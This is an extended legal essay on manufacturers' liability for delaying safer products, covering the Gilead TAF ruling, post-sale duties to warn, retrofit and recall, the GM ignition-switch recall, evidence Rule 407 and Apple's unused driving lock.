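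Gilead argued that a maker fulfils its duty of care by selling a product without defects. Goldman replied that courts require a defect in strict liability because makers would otherwise have to insure everyone their products hurt. Negligence claims are already limited because the plaintiff must prove that the maker had a duty and acted unreasonably. Goldman relied on *Mexicali Rose v. Superior Court* (1992), in which a chicken bone in an enchilada injured a diner. A bone is natural in a chicken dish, so the dish was not defective, but the diner could still sue the restaurant for preparing it carelessly. He also cited two cases about old machinery in which a jury could find the maker negligent for failing to warn or retrofit, even if the design had not been defective.

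Gilead also argued that if there was a duty, it should begin only once large phase 3 trials had established that the new drug was safe and effective. Goldman thought such a rule might be justified, but he had no evidence of how often drugs that look promising after phase 2 fail in phase 3. He left the question for the trial court, which never reached it because the Supreme Court took the case.

### The Rowland factors

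Groban had "substantial doubt" that a maker can be negligent towards users of a nondefective drug, but he did not decide the point. He assumed such a duty might exist and asked whether decisions about developing drugs should be an exception to it. California courts answer such questions with seven factors from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 case about what landowners owe to people on their property. Three concern how foreseeable the harm is, and four concern public policy. Judges apply them to a whole category of conduct, so what Gilead's managers thought in 2004 was not supposed to matter.

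#### Foreseeability and certainty of harm

The most important factor is whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Groban held that no drug maker can know from early trials that a new drug is safer than an old one. Side effects that are rare or slow to appear often emerge only in the third phase of trials. Federal law bars a company from claiming that a drug is safe before the FDA approves it. He reasoned that if a company cannot know the new drug is safer, it cannot foresee that a delay will hurt anyone.

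Negligence does not usually require knowledge of that kind. The owner of the tugs Montrose and Hooper did not know that a gale was coming, but knew that a radio would help if one did. In the same sense, a company can foresee harm from shelving a new drug if it thinks the drug has a fair chance of preventing kidney injuries in thousands of people.

But the patients could not easily rely on this point, because Goldman had limited the duty to companies with actual knowledge, which few will have after a two-week trial. If a fair chance were enough, the duty would apply to nearly every promising drug in a company's laboratory and begin to look like the endless obligation that Goldman rejected. Justice Evans, the only dissenter, would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew.

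A separate factor is the certainty that the plaintiffs suffered an injury. It favoured the patients, since kidney and bone damage is physical and courts know how to compensate it.

#### Closeness of the connection

Groban concluded that the connection between Gilead's decision and a patient's injury was too remote, because in 2004 TAF still had to succeed in large trials, win FDA approval and be prescribed by the patient's doctor. He illustrated the doctor's choice with a new drug that is less likely than the old one to cause liver failure but more likely to cause weight gain. Some doctors would reasonably keep their patients on the old drug.

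To show how uncertain the trials and approval were, he cited Gilead's figure, which the patients did not dispute, that fewer than one in eight drugs entering clinical trials gets approved. That figure is too pessimistic for a drug that has already done well in early trials. The FDA estimates that a drug has an 8 to 10 percent chance of getting through the remaining phases after it passes the first, and a 25 to 30 percent chance after it passes the second. TAF had finished a trial that combined the first two phases but was much smaller than a normal second-phase trial, so its chances on these estimates fall between those two ranges. They were probably better than that, because TAF delivered a substance that already worked in TDF.

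Evans answered that the company controlled the step that all the others depended on. The FDA cannot approve a drug that nobody submits, and a doctor cannot prescribe it. If TAF would have failed or a particular patient would have stayed on TDF, Gilead could prove that when the jury considered causation. This seems right for most of the uncertainties on Groban's list. They are good reasons why an individual patient might lose, but they give weaker support for excusing the company from any duty of care.

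#### Moral blame

The Court of Appeal had found that a company is blameworthy if its negligence leaves patients on a more dangerous drug. Goldman wrote that patients' willingness to accept serious side effects to stay alive does not excuse a company that prolongs those side effects unnecessarily.

Groban considered drug companies in general and saw many innocent reasons for delay. A company might prefer to spend its money on a disease that has no treatment, or it might expect patients to dislike a more complicated dosing schedule. He accepted that a company would be blameworthy for delaying a safer drug solely for profit if it could reliably know that the drug was safer, but he had already held that companies could not reliably know this.

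Evans stressed that Gilead made a great deal of money from people who needed tenofovir to survive and could not buy it from anyone else. Groban objected that almost every negligence claim against a business involves profit and unequal power. Evans replied that the Rowland analysis was meant to work that way.

Groban's approach makes sense as a rule for an industry, but it cannot show that Gilead behaved well. Its managers could have acted wrongly even without being certain that TAF was safer. If they believed that TAF would probably spare some patients serious injury, and shelved it only to protect sales, they wrongly put patients' kidneys at risk. But if they honestly thought the two drugs were about equally safe, they did nothing wrong by spending the money elsewhere.

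#### Preventing future harm

A duty might bring safer drugs to patients sooner. Groban thought companies already had enough incentive to sell them, because a safer drug wins customers and protects the company's reputation. He was more worried about the duty's unintended effects. Companies often develop a backup drug alongside their main candidate in case it fails. If good early results for the backup could later become evidence in a lawsuit, a company might not test it at all, or might hold back the main drug until it had tested every backup. It might also spend money on slightly improving an old treatment instead of looking for a new one, since nobody could sue it for neglecting a disease it had never treated.

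His point about incentives is weak for a company with a monopoly. If a rival might introduce a safer drug, a company has good reason to do so first. But if the company owns the rights to both drugs, many buyers of the new one would otherwise have bought the old one. The company may earn more by selling the old drug for most of its patent's life and switching patients just before generic copies arrive. Lawyers call this "product hopping", and Evans listed it among several well-known ways of prolonging a monopoly.

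Groban answered that Congress grants patents because new medicines are expensive and risky to develop, and that a special duty for patent holders would upset the balance Congress had chosen. This is a fair objection to a rule that applies only to patent holders, but it is less persuasive against an ordinary duty of care. A patent lets its owner stop others from making a drug. It does not excuse the owner from taking care of its customers.

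#### Burden and insurance

Gilead estimated that it would cost about $100 million to finish testing TAF and bring it to market. Groban also cited research that found a median cost of $19 million for a phase 3 trial. Evans cited internal Gilead documents that put the remaining cost of approval at $82 million, and evidence that the company had more than $700 million in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2003. She added that Gilead eventually paid for the trials anyway.

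Her last point fits the delay formula, which leaves out costs the company will pay sooner or later. But Groban was making a rule for all drug companies, and most backup drugs are never revived. For those, the duty would impose the whole cost. If each attempt costs $100 million and 25 to 30 percent succeed, each safer drug costs roughly $330 million to $400 million. Divided among 24,000 patients, that is $14,000 to $17,000 each, which is not much to prevent a serious kidney injury. The same total would be far too much for a backup that spared a few hundred people a mild side effect. A jury could consider this difference when deciding whether a company acted reasonably, but the majority's exception covers both cases.

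The last factor is insurance. Goldman had found too little information to say anything about it. Groban thought the new liability would raise premiums and therefore the price of medicines. He relied mainly on what the court had said in 1988 when it exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for their design. He had no figures for the cost of insuring against such a claim, so this factor adds little to the analysis.

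### Would liability chill innovation?

The majority relied heavily on the fear that lawsuits will discourage research, a fear based largely on predictions by Gilead and its supporters. Evans noted that in 2017 the same court rejected a similar prediction about liability for drug warnings because the company in that case offered no good evidence for it. Economists have since collected some evidence, mostly on medical devices.

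The clearest example of liability chilling innovation involves implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, people injured by the implants sued DuPont, which had supplied material for them. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that large suppliers of such materials then left the market and innovation in other permanent implants fell sharply, though DuPont's own innovation did not suffer. The suppliers had faced enormous liability for a product that earned them very little, so they had an obvious reason to leave. Gilead's position was nearly the opposite, because tenofovir was worth more than $100 billion in sales.

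Lawsuits against the makers themselves have a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company defending a mass lawsuit over one type of device was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type while the lawsuit lasted, which was about seven years on average. Other companies making the same type also applied less often, though the drop was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, applications for other types of device did not fall, and the companies filed as many patents as before.

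Companies that are already in trouble might both attract lawsuits and launch fewer products, so the economists also looked at differences in litigation that had other causes. For example, the FDA kept injury reports for about 100 types of device out of its public database for years, which affected how likely people were to sue. A 2008 US Supreme Court ruling blocked many lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Both comparisons supported the finding that companies launch fewer new products when they face more litigation.

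The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than the earlier ones. Older research also suggests that liability can encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), as reported by Galasso and Luo, found that large American firms with higher liability premiums tended to spend more on research. Another study found that device patents fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability.

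This is fairly strong evidence that liability does not stop medical research. But a 40 percent fall in applications is still a substantial delay, and lawyers sometimes cause such delays on purpose by advising companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the change may help prove that the original was defective. A legal duty to act quickly could therefore delay some products.

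None of these studies measured the effect of liability for shelving a safer product, which is the liability Groban feared. The Gilead claim would have made a company liable for failing to pursue a safer product it had discovered, rather than for what it sold, as in an ordinary lawsuit. Such liability gives companies a particular reason not to look for safer products. I expect this effect to be limited, because Groban himself describes backup research as essential, and a company without it would have nothing to sell if its main drug failed. His worry that money would move from untreated diseases to small improvements is harder to dismiss, because a count of new devices does not show which patients went without treatment.

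### A simpler reason for the same result

Chief Justice Guerrero agreed that Gilead should win but did not join the majority's reasoning. In her view, a person who sues a manufacturer over an injury from its product must prove a defect, whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability, and it was enough to decide the case that these patients had not tried to. California's general duty of care dates from 1872, but for decades afterwards people who had not dealt directly with a manufacturer could rarely sue it. Judges removed that barrier by developing the law of defective products. Guerrero thought the patients could not ignore that law and rely on the general duty alone.

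She also pointed out that companies already have to consider alternatives under the design tests. If a safer design is worth its cost, a company that leaves it out may be liable for a defect. The duty the patients proposed would therefore matter only for alternatives that the design tests do not require, and she saw no reason to require those.

This argument works well for a single product that could have had a better part, such as a saw without a brake, but less well for two products that suit different people. It could be reasonable to sell TDF, because some patients do best on it, and still unreasonable to keep TAF from everyone else. The design tests address whether TDF should have been on the market in that form, not whether there should have been a second drug beside it.

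Guerrero's reasoning is narrower than Groban's because it assumes nothing about a wider duty, but it would protect far more companies. It applies to scooters and cars as well as drugs, and it does not depend on clinical trials. Justice Kruger joined Groban's opinion but wrote separately, with two colleagues, to stress that the majority had assumed a wider duty only for the sake of argument. Those three and Guerrero, four of the seven judges, read the existing cases as requiring a defect. One of the four was sitting temporarily from a lower court, and Kruger left room for a theory that nobody has yet proposed. Still, the court would probably be skeptical of a similar claim against a car maker.

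Evans thought the majority had put the burden on the wrong party. Everyone owes a duty of care unless there is a clear reason for an exception, so Gilead had to justify one, and the patients did not have to find an earlier case like theirs. She also denied that the subject was too hard for a jury. California juries already decide whether surgeons were careless and which asbestos product caused a cancer. When a patient claims that a drug's design is defective, juries weigh the same kind of scientific evidence that they would have seen in this case.

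Groban replied that a jury in a design case uses fairly complete evidence to judge a product that reached the market, while a jury here would have to reconstruct years of decisions about a drug that was still unproven. He also said that Evans had cited no case from any state that imposed liability on the patients' theory, and that such liability would be new "anywhere".

That last claim looks wrong, because the patients' theory was not quite as new as Groban suggested. Goldman had cited *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories*, a 1987 federal appeal about a vaccine, decided under Idaho law. The jury had cleared the maker of strict liability but found it negligent. The appeal court held that the verdicts were consistent, because the jury could have decided that the vaccine was not defective but that the maker was careless in failing to develop a safer one it knew about. Groban did not discuss the case.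 It does not bind California, and in 2021 a federal court applying Wisconsin law took the opposite view on whether a defect is required.

### If the safer drug had been ready to ship

If the FDA had approved TAF in 2010 and Gilead had kept it off the market until 2015, most of the majority's reasons would no longer apply. Gilead would have large trials showing that TAF was easier on the kidneys and bones, so it could foresee that some patients would suffer because of the delay. With the trials and the FDA's review finished, only doctors' choices would remain uncertain. Gilead would already have spent most of the $100 million. A shortage of factory space might explain a delay of a few months, but hardly one of five years.

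Groban seems to have seen the difference. He called the patients' proposal especially burdensome because it was "not merely a duty to market an already developed and approved safer drug". Yet he concluded, without limiting the point to undeveloped or unapproved drugs, that drug makers owe users of a nondefective drug no duty of care in deciding "whether and when to commercialize" a safer one. That wording also covers a company that is holding back an approved drug. Evans complained that the ruling appears to protect companies even after third-phase trials, and she is right given how it is worded.

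The court's reasons would therefore support Gilead's fallback rule, under which a duty begins after the third phase, but the rule it announced is close to the complete exemption that Gilead originally wanted. A later court could follow either. California judges often say that a case is no authority for a proposition it did not consider, and this case did not involve an approved drug waiting to be released. I think a court could fairly use that principle to let the warehouse claim go ahead, though a cautious trial judge might well follow the rule as worded.

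Even then, the patients in the real case would gain little. If the duty begins with approval, a company that wants to delay can stop development before approval, as Gilead allegedly did. The patients made this point against Gilead's fallback rule in the Court of Appeal. The company decides when to start its large trials, so it also largely decides when it will "know" that the new drug is safer. A court could treat a company as wilfully blind if it stops testing to avoid the answer, but the court would then have to ask why the company stopped, and the majority wanted to keep that question away from juries.

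### What the ruling leaves open

Groban expressly did not decide whether companies in other industries have a duty to replace nondefective products. He warned that the patients' theory might also apply to car makers that could have offered automatic emergency braking sooner. Evans thought this was a poor comparison because a driver who wants that feature can buy another make of car, while a patient who needed tenofovir had to buy it from Gilead.

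If a jury found that Omar's scooter was not defective, most of Groban's reasons for protecting drug makers would not apply to the scooter company, because the speed cap was already tested and ready to send. But Omar would first have to persuade the court that a maker can be negligent without selling a defective product. Groban only assumed this, and Guerrero would reject the claim at once.

Omar would do better to argue that the scooter was defective. The ruling does not affect claims of negligent design, and Groban suggested that even a drug patient might win one by pointing to a better alternative. This may not help drug patients much. They would face the federal law that the Gilead patients were trying to avoid, and they might have to prove that the FDA would have approved the alternative, but Omar has neither problem. The ruling also does not protect a company like Cutter if the old product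 is defective, and a jury could well have found that unheated clotting factor was defective once heated concentrate was available.

A company that misleads the public or withholds important information can also still face claims for fraud or under consumer-protection law. The Gilead patients brought such a claim and lost it in 2024. Goldman held that Gilead did not have to tell them about TAF, because they could not have taken it and knowing about it would not have made any of the available drugs better or worse.

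That reasoning, though harsh, is logical for someone who needs treatment now, but it does not carry over easily to a scooter. If the company had told Omar in July that a safer version was ready, he could have waited for it, bought another make or taken the bus. The trial results also provided information about the existing scooter as well as its replacement. If the company's advertising misled him about either, he may have a better claim over the advertising than over the delay.

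## Products already sold: warning, retrofit and recall

Ruth's best complaint is about what the company did after it sold her the scooter. It could have warned her about steep hills, retrofitted the scooter by adding the cap, or recalled it, which means asking owners to return a product for repair, replacement or a refund. American courts widely accept a duty to warn existing owners. Most reject a duty to retrofit or recall unless a regulator orders it or the company undertakes it, though statutes impose these duties in some cases.

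### Warning people who already own the product

Under section 10 of the 1998 *Restatement* on products liability, a seller must warn existing owners if four conditions hold:

1. The product is seriously dangerous, and the seller is aware of this or ought to be.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
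4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The scooter company probably met all four conditions in March. It had the trial results, and it could reach most owners through their phones at almost no cost. Ruth could have acted on a warning by walking down the steepest hills. Riders may have known that hills are dangerous, but they had not seen the trial results. So the company should have warned them even if it had a good reason to hold back the cap.

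Reed Smith (1998) explains that the post-sale duty to warn covers risks nobody knew about at the time of sale. States disagree about whether the product must also have been defective when it was sold, as Dinsmore (2021) notes. Illinois has rejected the duty altogether, according to Bexis (2024), a defence-side blogger.

Companies dislike the duty because it has no obvious end. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes two law professors, Henderson and Twerski, who called it "timeless" and a "monster duty". A maker may also struggle to find the current owner of a product that has been resold several times. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) explains the main argument for the duty, which is that the maker hears about accidents that individual owners never learn of. Owners who get a warning can at least decide whether to keep using the product.

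### A continuing duty to improve

The widest post-sale duty in American law arose from an air crash. On 20 June 1956, a Lockheed Constellation was returning to New York with a propeller spinning out of control. The propeller came off and cut through the cabin, the aircraft burned, and everyone on board died. United Aircraft had delivered the propeller system eleven months earlier. Since January 1956 it had been supplying Pitch Lock, a device that limits propeller overspeed, for Douglas aircraft, but it had not adapted the device for Constellations.

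In *Noel v. United Aircraft Corporation*, the trial judge held that United had a "continuing duty" to improve its propellers because lives depended on them. Kalodner (1964) upheld that decision on appeal. When United asked for a rehearing, Kalodner added two grounds that were more conventional: the design was already defective at delivery, when United knew of 10 serious accidents and 57 lesser ones, and United had never told the airline about those accidents.

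Judge Hastie voted with Kalodner because of the missing warning, but thought the continuing duty "may well be unsound". Two other judges wanted to reconsider the case, and one of them, Biggs, asked whether a maker has "a legal duty, as well as a moral one" to supply a protective device after the sale. These doubts within the court make *Noel* weak support for a legal duty to supply one.

In *Braniff Airways, Inc. v. Curtiss-Wright Corporation* (1969), the Second Circuit imposed a narrower duty without needing to adopt the rule in *Noel*. An engine cylinder had broken off an airliner near Miami in 1958, and there was evidence that the engine's maker had known of similar failures for eight months without taking effective action. The court held that a maker who discovers a dangerous design defect in such a product must remedy it or, if a complete remedy is not feasible, at least warn users and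 explain how to reduce the danger. This order of priorities is sensible. It means that a maker short of parts may be excused for a late repair but must still warn users promptly.

### Why most courts reject a duty to retrofit

In 1986, a 22-year-old press crushed the thumb of Michael Gregory, a sheet metal worker. A jury awarded him $1 million after the judge told jurors that a manufacturer who learns of a design defect must take reasonable steps to correct it. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a new trial in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (Riley, 1995).

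Riley considered the duty unnecessary when a product was defective from the start, because the injured person can already recover in full for the original defect. Evidence about later inventions might also confuse the jury about what the maker should have done in 1964. Riley feared that a duty to update products that were outdated only because technology had improved would discourage companies from developing safer ones. Riley left recalls to legislatures and agencies, which can weigh the cost of finding and repairing every unit.

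The first of these arguments doesn't help Ruth if her scooter was not defective when she bought it. It can also fail for people whose defective product is old, because some states bar product claims a fixed number of years after the sale. The argument about agencies is better, because a jury sees one injured person and not the whole cost of a recall. But an agency may fail to act, as CPSC did when it abandoned its table-saw rule.

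Gregory's case also shows a weakness in relying on warnings alone. The maker had sent his employer roughly thirty mailings about updates. According to its lawyer, it had also quoted a price for a two-handed control eight months before the accident, and the employer had declined. Gregory was the one at risk but could not order the part. Another letter to his employer would not have saved his thumb, but a free retrofit might have.

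Justice Cavanagh, dissenting, would have let juries consider a range of post-sale duties for products defective when sold. He quoted a list of relevant facts, including the product's price, the number sold, whether the maker knew who was using it, and the size of the danger. That approach would distinguish a cheap correction to a few identifiable machines from a search for millions of old appliances. A few courts have reasoned this way. *Ostendorf v. Clark Equipment Co* (Johnstone, 2003) describes an Arizona case in which the court recognised a duty to retrofit a mining shovel partly because the maker had sold only 120 of them. Finding owners also costs much less when a company can update its products remotely.

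### Companies that start a retrofit

Under Section 11 of the *Restatement*, a company can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a regulator specifically ordered the recall or the company undertook one itself. In either case, the injured person must also show that the company failed to act reasonably in carrying out the recall.

The best-known example of an undertaking is a case about a Bell helicopter that lost a tail rotor blade over Texas in 1975 and crashed. Bell had sold it in 1961 with the best blades then available. Owners often skipped inspections or flew blades beyond their 600-hour limit, so in 1970 Bell introduced a tougher blade. In its bulletin, Bell described the new blade only as longer-lasting and more tolerant of damage. The helicopter's owner decided against switching, which would have cost about $2,700.

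In *Bell Helicopter Co. v. Bradshaw*, Bissett (1979) held that Bell had assumed a duty to replace the old blades and then had to use reasonable means to complete the replacement. Bell could have ordered its authorised service stations to replace the blades, or told owners plainly how serious the danger was. One of those stations had owned the helicopter in this case from 1969 to 1973 and had sold it with the old system still fitted.

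That last fact makes the result fair, but the idea that Bell assumed a duty by offering a better part is troubling, because a company could then avoid the duty by offering nothing. Johnstone made this objection in the case of a forklift that tipped over in 1994 and crushed its driver's foot. The maker, Clark, had developed a restraining seat in 1983 and offered to fit it free to older forklifts. The airline that owned this forklift said it never received the offer.

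Kentucky's highest court refused to adopt section 11 because companies might stop running voluntary campaigns if an incomplete one could make them liable. It would hold a company liable for a voluntary campaign only if there were a further reason, such as the campaign having increased the danger or somebody having relied on it. The driver could still argue that the forklift was defective when Clark sold it.

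The court's worry is reasonable but may be overstated, because section 11 requires a company only to run its campaign with reasonable care, not to reach every owner. The Kentucky rule also gives little help to owners who never hear about a campaign, since they can hardly rely on the campaign.

### Deadlines set by statute

Congress has largely replaced this uncertainty with fixed obligations for vehicles. A car maker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. It must also notify owners and remedy the defect by repairing the car, replacing it or refunding the price. The remedy is free if the first buyer bought the car within the 15 years before the notice. These obligations apply even if no one has been hurt.

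Because the five days start when the company determines that there is a defect, managers may be tempted to delay that determination. Gilead's patients made a similar complaint, that the company controlled when its own trials would begin. In 1983, in an earlier case against General Motors, a federal court reduced this problem for cars by holding that the duty also arises when the maker should have determined that there was a defect.

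For most other consumer goods, the maker, importer, distributor or retailer must report to CPSC immediately once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than ten working days.

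This threshold is lower than a finding that the product is definitely defective. The scooter company could still argue that riders face only an ordinary risk on hills, but it would have to reach that conclusion within weeks of seeing the accident reports and trial results. Reporting does not automatically lead to a recall, since CPSC may find the hazard too small to justify one. If the agency finds a substantial hazard, it can negotiate a recall or, after a hearing, order one.

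### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2001 General Motors (GM) specified that turning the ignition switch of a new small car out of the "run" position should take at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque, about the twist from a 1.5-kilogram weight hanging one centimetre from the pivot. Early versions repeatedly fell below this minimum in tests. The engineer in charge told the supplier that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway, partly to keep production on schedule. GM admitted these facts in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

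A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key and shut off the engine while the car was moving. The driver would then lose power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

#### The fixes GM turned down

Customers complained almost immediately. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six inquiries into changing the design of new cars, and in March 2005 engineers closed it because none of the proposed fixes was "an acceptable business case". One proposal was to replace the slot in the key's head with a small hole, so that the key ring could not slide to one side and pull harder on the switch. This change would have greatly reduced the shutoffs for less than a dollar a car. At a congressional hearing in 2014, Representative Diana DeGette put the cost of a better switch at 57 cents.

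The better key would have cost less than $2.6 million in parts for all 2.59 million cars that GM eventually recalled. GM later paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit over one crash.

The engineers had decided that the shutoffs were not a safety problem, which would make even a dollar too much to spend on preventing them. But that decision was hard to defend in 2005. One manager objected at the time that a sudden loss of steering and braking power was dangerous. Some GM employees had also understood since 2001 that airbags would not work with the ignition off, although the people judging the switch seem not to have connected this to the shutoffs. GM therefore had at least constructive knowledge of the danger years before its investigators traced the deaths to the switch.

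GM instead sent its dealers a bulletin telling them to give customers who complained an insert that turned the key's slot into a hole. A manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin so that it would not attract NHTSA's attention. By 2014, about 430 customers had received the insert.

#### The silent redesign

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one for new cars. He kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures seemed not to occur in cars built after 2006, but they could not explain why, and the engineer denied making any relevant change. GM also had to recall some newer cars because garages might have fitted the old switch as a spare part.

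The redesign helped people who bought the later cars. Owners of earlier cars still had the switch that GM had thought worth replacing, and the redesign made the danger to them harder to discover.

#### Twenty months

In the spring of 2012, GM engineers examining crashed Cobalts at a scrapyard noticed how easily the ignition keys turned, and bought scales from a bait shop to measure the force. In May they returned with better instruments and confirmed that in most of the cars from the 2003 to 2007 model years, the force needed to turn the key was below the 2001 specification. By then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, certain people at GM had actual knowledge of a safety defect. The company notified NHTSA on 7 February 2014, about 20 months late.

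Managers spent much of that time looking for an affordable repair, securing enough parts and trying to explain why newer cars were safe. One said that the last thing GM needed was to announce a recall before it could repair customers' cars. That was a fair concern about organising repairs, but it did not justify silence, because GM could have told owners at once to take everything off their key rings, as it had advised dealers to tell customers in 2005. Meanwhile, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the old switch under a GM certificate that covered the ignition system. In June 2013, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag failed to inflate.

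In April 2013 a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia exposed the redesign by showing the engineer X-rays of an old switch and a newer one. The part that held the key in place was visibly longer in the newer switch. GM waited another nine months to recall the cars.

#### The deaths and the settlement

GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the ignition switch may have kept the front airbags from inflating. The compensation fund it set up accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). The fund's figures are the better guide to the harm, because a car that suddenly loses power steering can injure people whether or not an airbag fails. But the fund did not require the proof a court would have demanded.

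In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor. Prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud over the used-car certificates, but agreed to defer the case for three years and then drop it if GM complied. They used those charges because Congress had provided no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline. Prosecutors charged no individuals (Bloomberg, *GM to Pay $900 Million After Probe Into Faulty Ignition*, 2015).

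Managers at other companies could therefore conclude that a late recall might cost their employer a lot of money but have no consequences for them personally. The consumer-product law is stricter on this point, since people who knowingly and wilfully fail to report can go to prison. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers that caught fire, of failing to report the danger.

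### Using a later fix as evidence

Some lawyers advise against redesigning a product during a lawsuit because they fear the change will be used as evidence against the company. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits that use. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning.

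The rule exists partly because a later fix is poor evidence of earlier fault. A careful company may improve its product because it learned something from the accident. The rule is also meant to encourage repairs by reducing the legal risk of making them.

A court can admit evidence of the fix for other purposes. If the company claims that a safer design was not feasible, the plaintiff can point to the design the company later adopted. The plaintiff may also use the fix to contradict a witness, though judges usually apply this exception narrowly, because otherwise almost any defence of the old product would let the evidence in.

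Rule 407 applies only to changes made after the injury. GM strengthened its switch in April 2006. In federal court, a driver hurt in 2005 generally could not use the new switch to prove that the old one was defective, but Rule 407 would not stop a driver hurt in 2010 from doing so. Similarly, if the scooter company released the cap after Ruth's fall in October, she could not use the release to prove fault. She could still use the trial results and the finished update that the managers had in March, because these existed before she fell.

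#### Does the rule encourage prompt fixes?

There is little direct evidence that excluding evidence of later safety fixes from trials encourages companies to make them. A company selling thousands of dangerous products already has a strong reason to fix them after the first injury, since it will face more claims if it doesn't, and the next plaintiff can show that it knew of the danger. California's Supreme Court used this reasoning in 1974 when it refused to exclude evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases. Kentucky also admits this evidence in product cases, so a company that sells nationwide cannot count on having it excluded everywhere.

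The rule probably matters most when managers are unsure whether a fix is worthwhile and their lawyers want to wait for a lawsuit to end. It does not protect a company that acts before anyone is hurt. If that company improves its new products but leaves the old ones in use, people later injured by the old ones can cite the improvement as evidence. This gives a company worried about liability a reason to retrofit the old products too, but also a reason to hide the change or not make it.

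In the helicopter case, the jury heard that after the crash Bell had ordered owners to replace the old blades and effectively removed them from the market. Texas courts ordinarily excluded such evidence when it was offered to prove negligence, but Bell had not objected. The evidence was damaging because it showed that Bell could probably have done the same years earlier.

### What makes companies recall sooner?

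*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (2017), by Meike Eilert and colleagues, found that car makers tended to take longer to issue a recall when the problem was more severe. This tendency was weaker for brands with a strong reputation for reliability or a recent severe recall. Investors also punished delay, so waiting was not generally good for shareholders. A severe problem may take longer to investigate, but it also exposes a company to more lawsuits and worse publicity, which gives managers a bad reason to delay the most important recalls.

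The makeup of a company's board may also affect how quickly it announces a recall. Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues reported in 2021 that companies with women on their boards announced the most serious medical-product recalls about 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards. This does not prove that the women caused the difference, because companies that appoint them may be better run in other ways.

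GM's records show that it could act much faster than it did on the ignition switch. In 2012, its recalls took an average of 84 days from identifying a problem to carrying out the recall, including 13 days from the start of the formal process to the decision. GM investigated the switch for about 804 days before starting that process in November 2013, then took another 87 days to decide. For most of that time, the people responsible discussed the switch in separate meetings, outside the process that would have forced a decision.

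## Safety features that phones and social media left off

Apple and Meta can add safeguards to iPhones and Instagram accounts through software updates, while a car maker that recalls a model has to find the cars and fit new parts. Apple and Meta therefore have fewer practical excuses for delay than General Motors had, but each held some safeguards for years before turning them on. People injured by distracted drivers have had little success suing phone companies for leaving out a protection. Plaintiffs have done better when they argued that the product itself was dangerous or that the company had misled the public.

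### Apple's driving lock

On 24 December 2014, the Modisette family stopped on a Texas highway because of police activity. Garrett Wilhelm, who was using Apple's video-calling app FaceTime while driving, crashed into their car at highway speed. Five-year-old Moriah Modisette died, and her parents and sister were severely injured.

In December 2008, Apple applied for a patent on technology that would disable functions such as texting while the phone's owner was driving. It received the patent in April 2014 and released Wilhelm's model, the iPhone 6 Plus, that September without the technology. The family argued that Apple should have included it.

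In *Modisette v. Apple Inc* (2018), Justice Danner of the California Court of Appeal upheld the pretrial dismissal of the family's case, holding that Apple owed them no duty of care. Danner used the Rowland factors, which Groban later applied to Gilead, and found that the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too weak and the burden of such a duty would be too great. Several other factors favoured the family. Accidents were foreseeable, since Apple had described texting while driving as "a major concern" in its own patent application, and crashes involving mobile phones had killed 455 people in the United States in 2013. Moral blame and the prevention of future harm also counted against Apple.

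On the connection between Apple's conduct and the harm, Danner distinguished an earlier case in which workers had carried asbestos fibres home on their clothes and members of their households had developed cancer. Danner reasoned that those employers had created the danger by using asbestos, whereas Apple had only made it possible for Wilhelm to call while driving, much as the makers of maps, radios and coffee make other distractions possible. "Nothing that Apple did induced Wilhelm's reckless driving," Danner wrote.

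The reasoning about the burden is less convincing. Danner feared that the duty might stop manufacturers from allowing any phone use while driving, although California permits hands-free calls and, on a mounted phone, a single swipe or tap. But a phone could block video calls at highway speed and still read out directions. The effect on passengers is a better reason for caution, because a phone that detects only speed would also lock for someone in the back seat or on a train.

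The family's strict liability claim did not require a duty of care, but it failed on causation. Danner accepted, for the purposes of the appeal, that the crash would not have happened if Apple had included the lock. It also would not have happened without the police activity that stopped the traffic. In Danner's view, the missing lock only made the crash possible, and Wilhelm caused the crash by taking his attention off the road.

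#### Why the patent did not help

The patent was useful evidence that Apple knew about the danger and had thought of a remedy, but the family lost on other grounds. Danner assumed that Apple already had the technology when it made Wilhelm's phone, so even proof that the lock was ready to ship would not have changed the result. For the same reason, the court refused to consider Do Not Disturb While Driving, a feature Apple introduced in about June 2017.

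A patent does not oblige its owner to use the invention. It is also weak evidence of how far a fix has progressed, since a company can patent one long before it has a product that works reliably for millions of people. If courts treated a patent as a promise to deploy, companies would have a reason not to patent their safety ideas.

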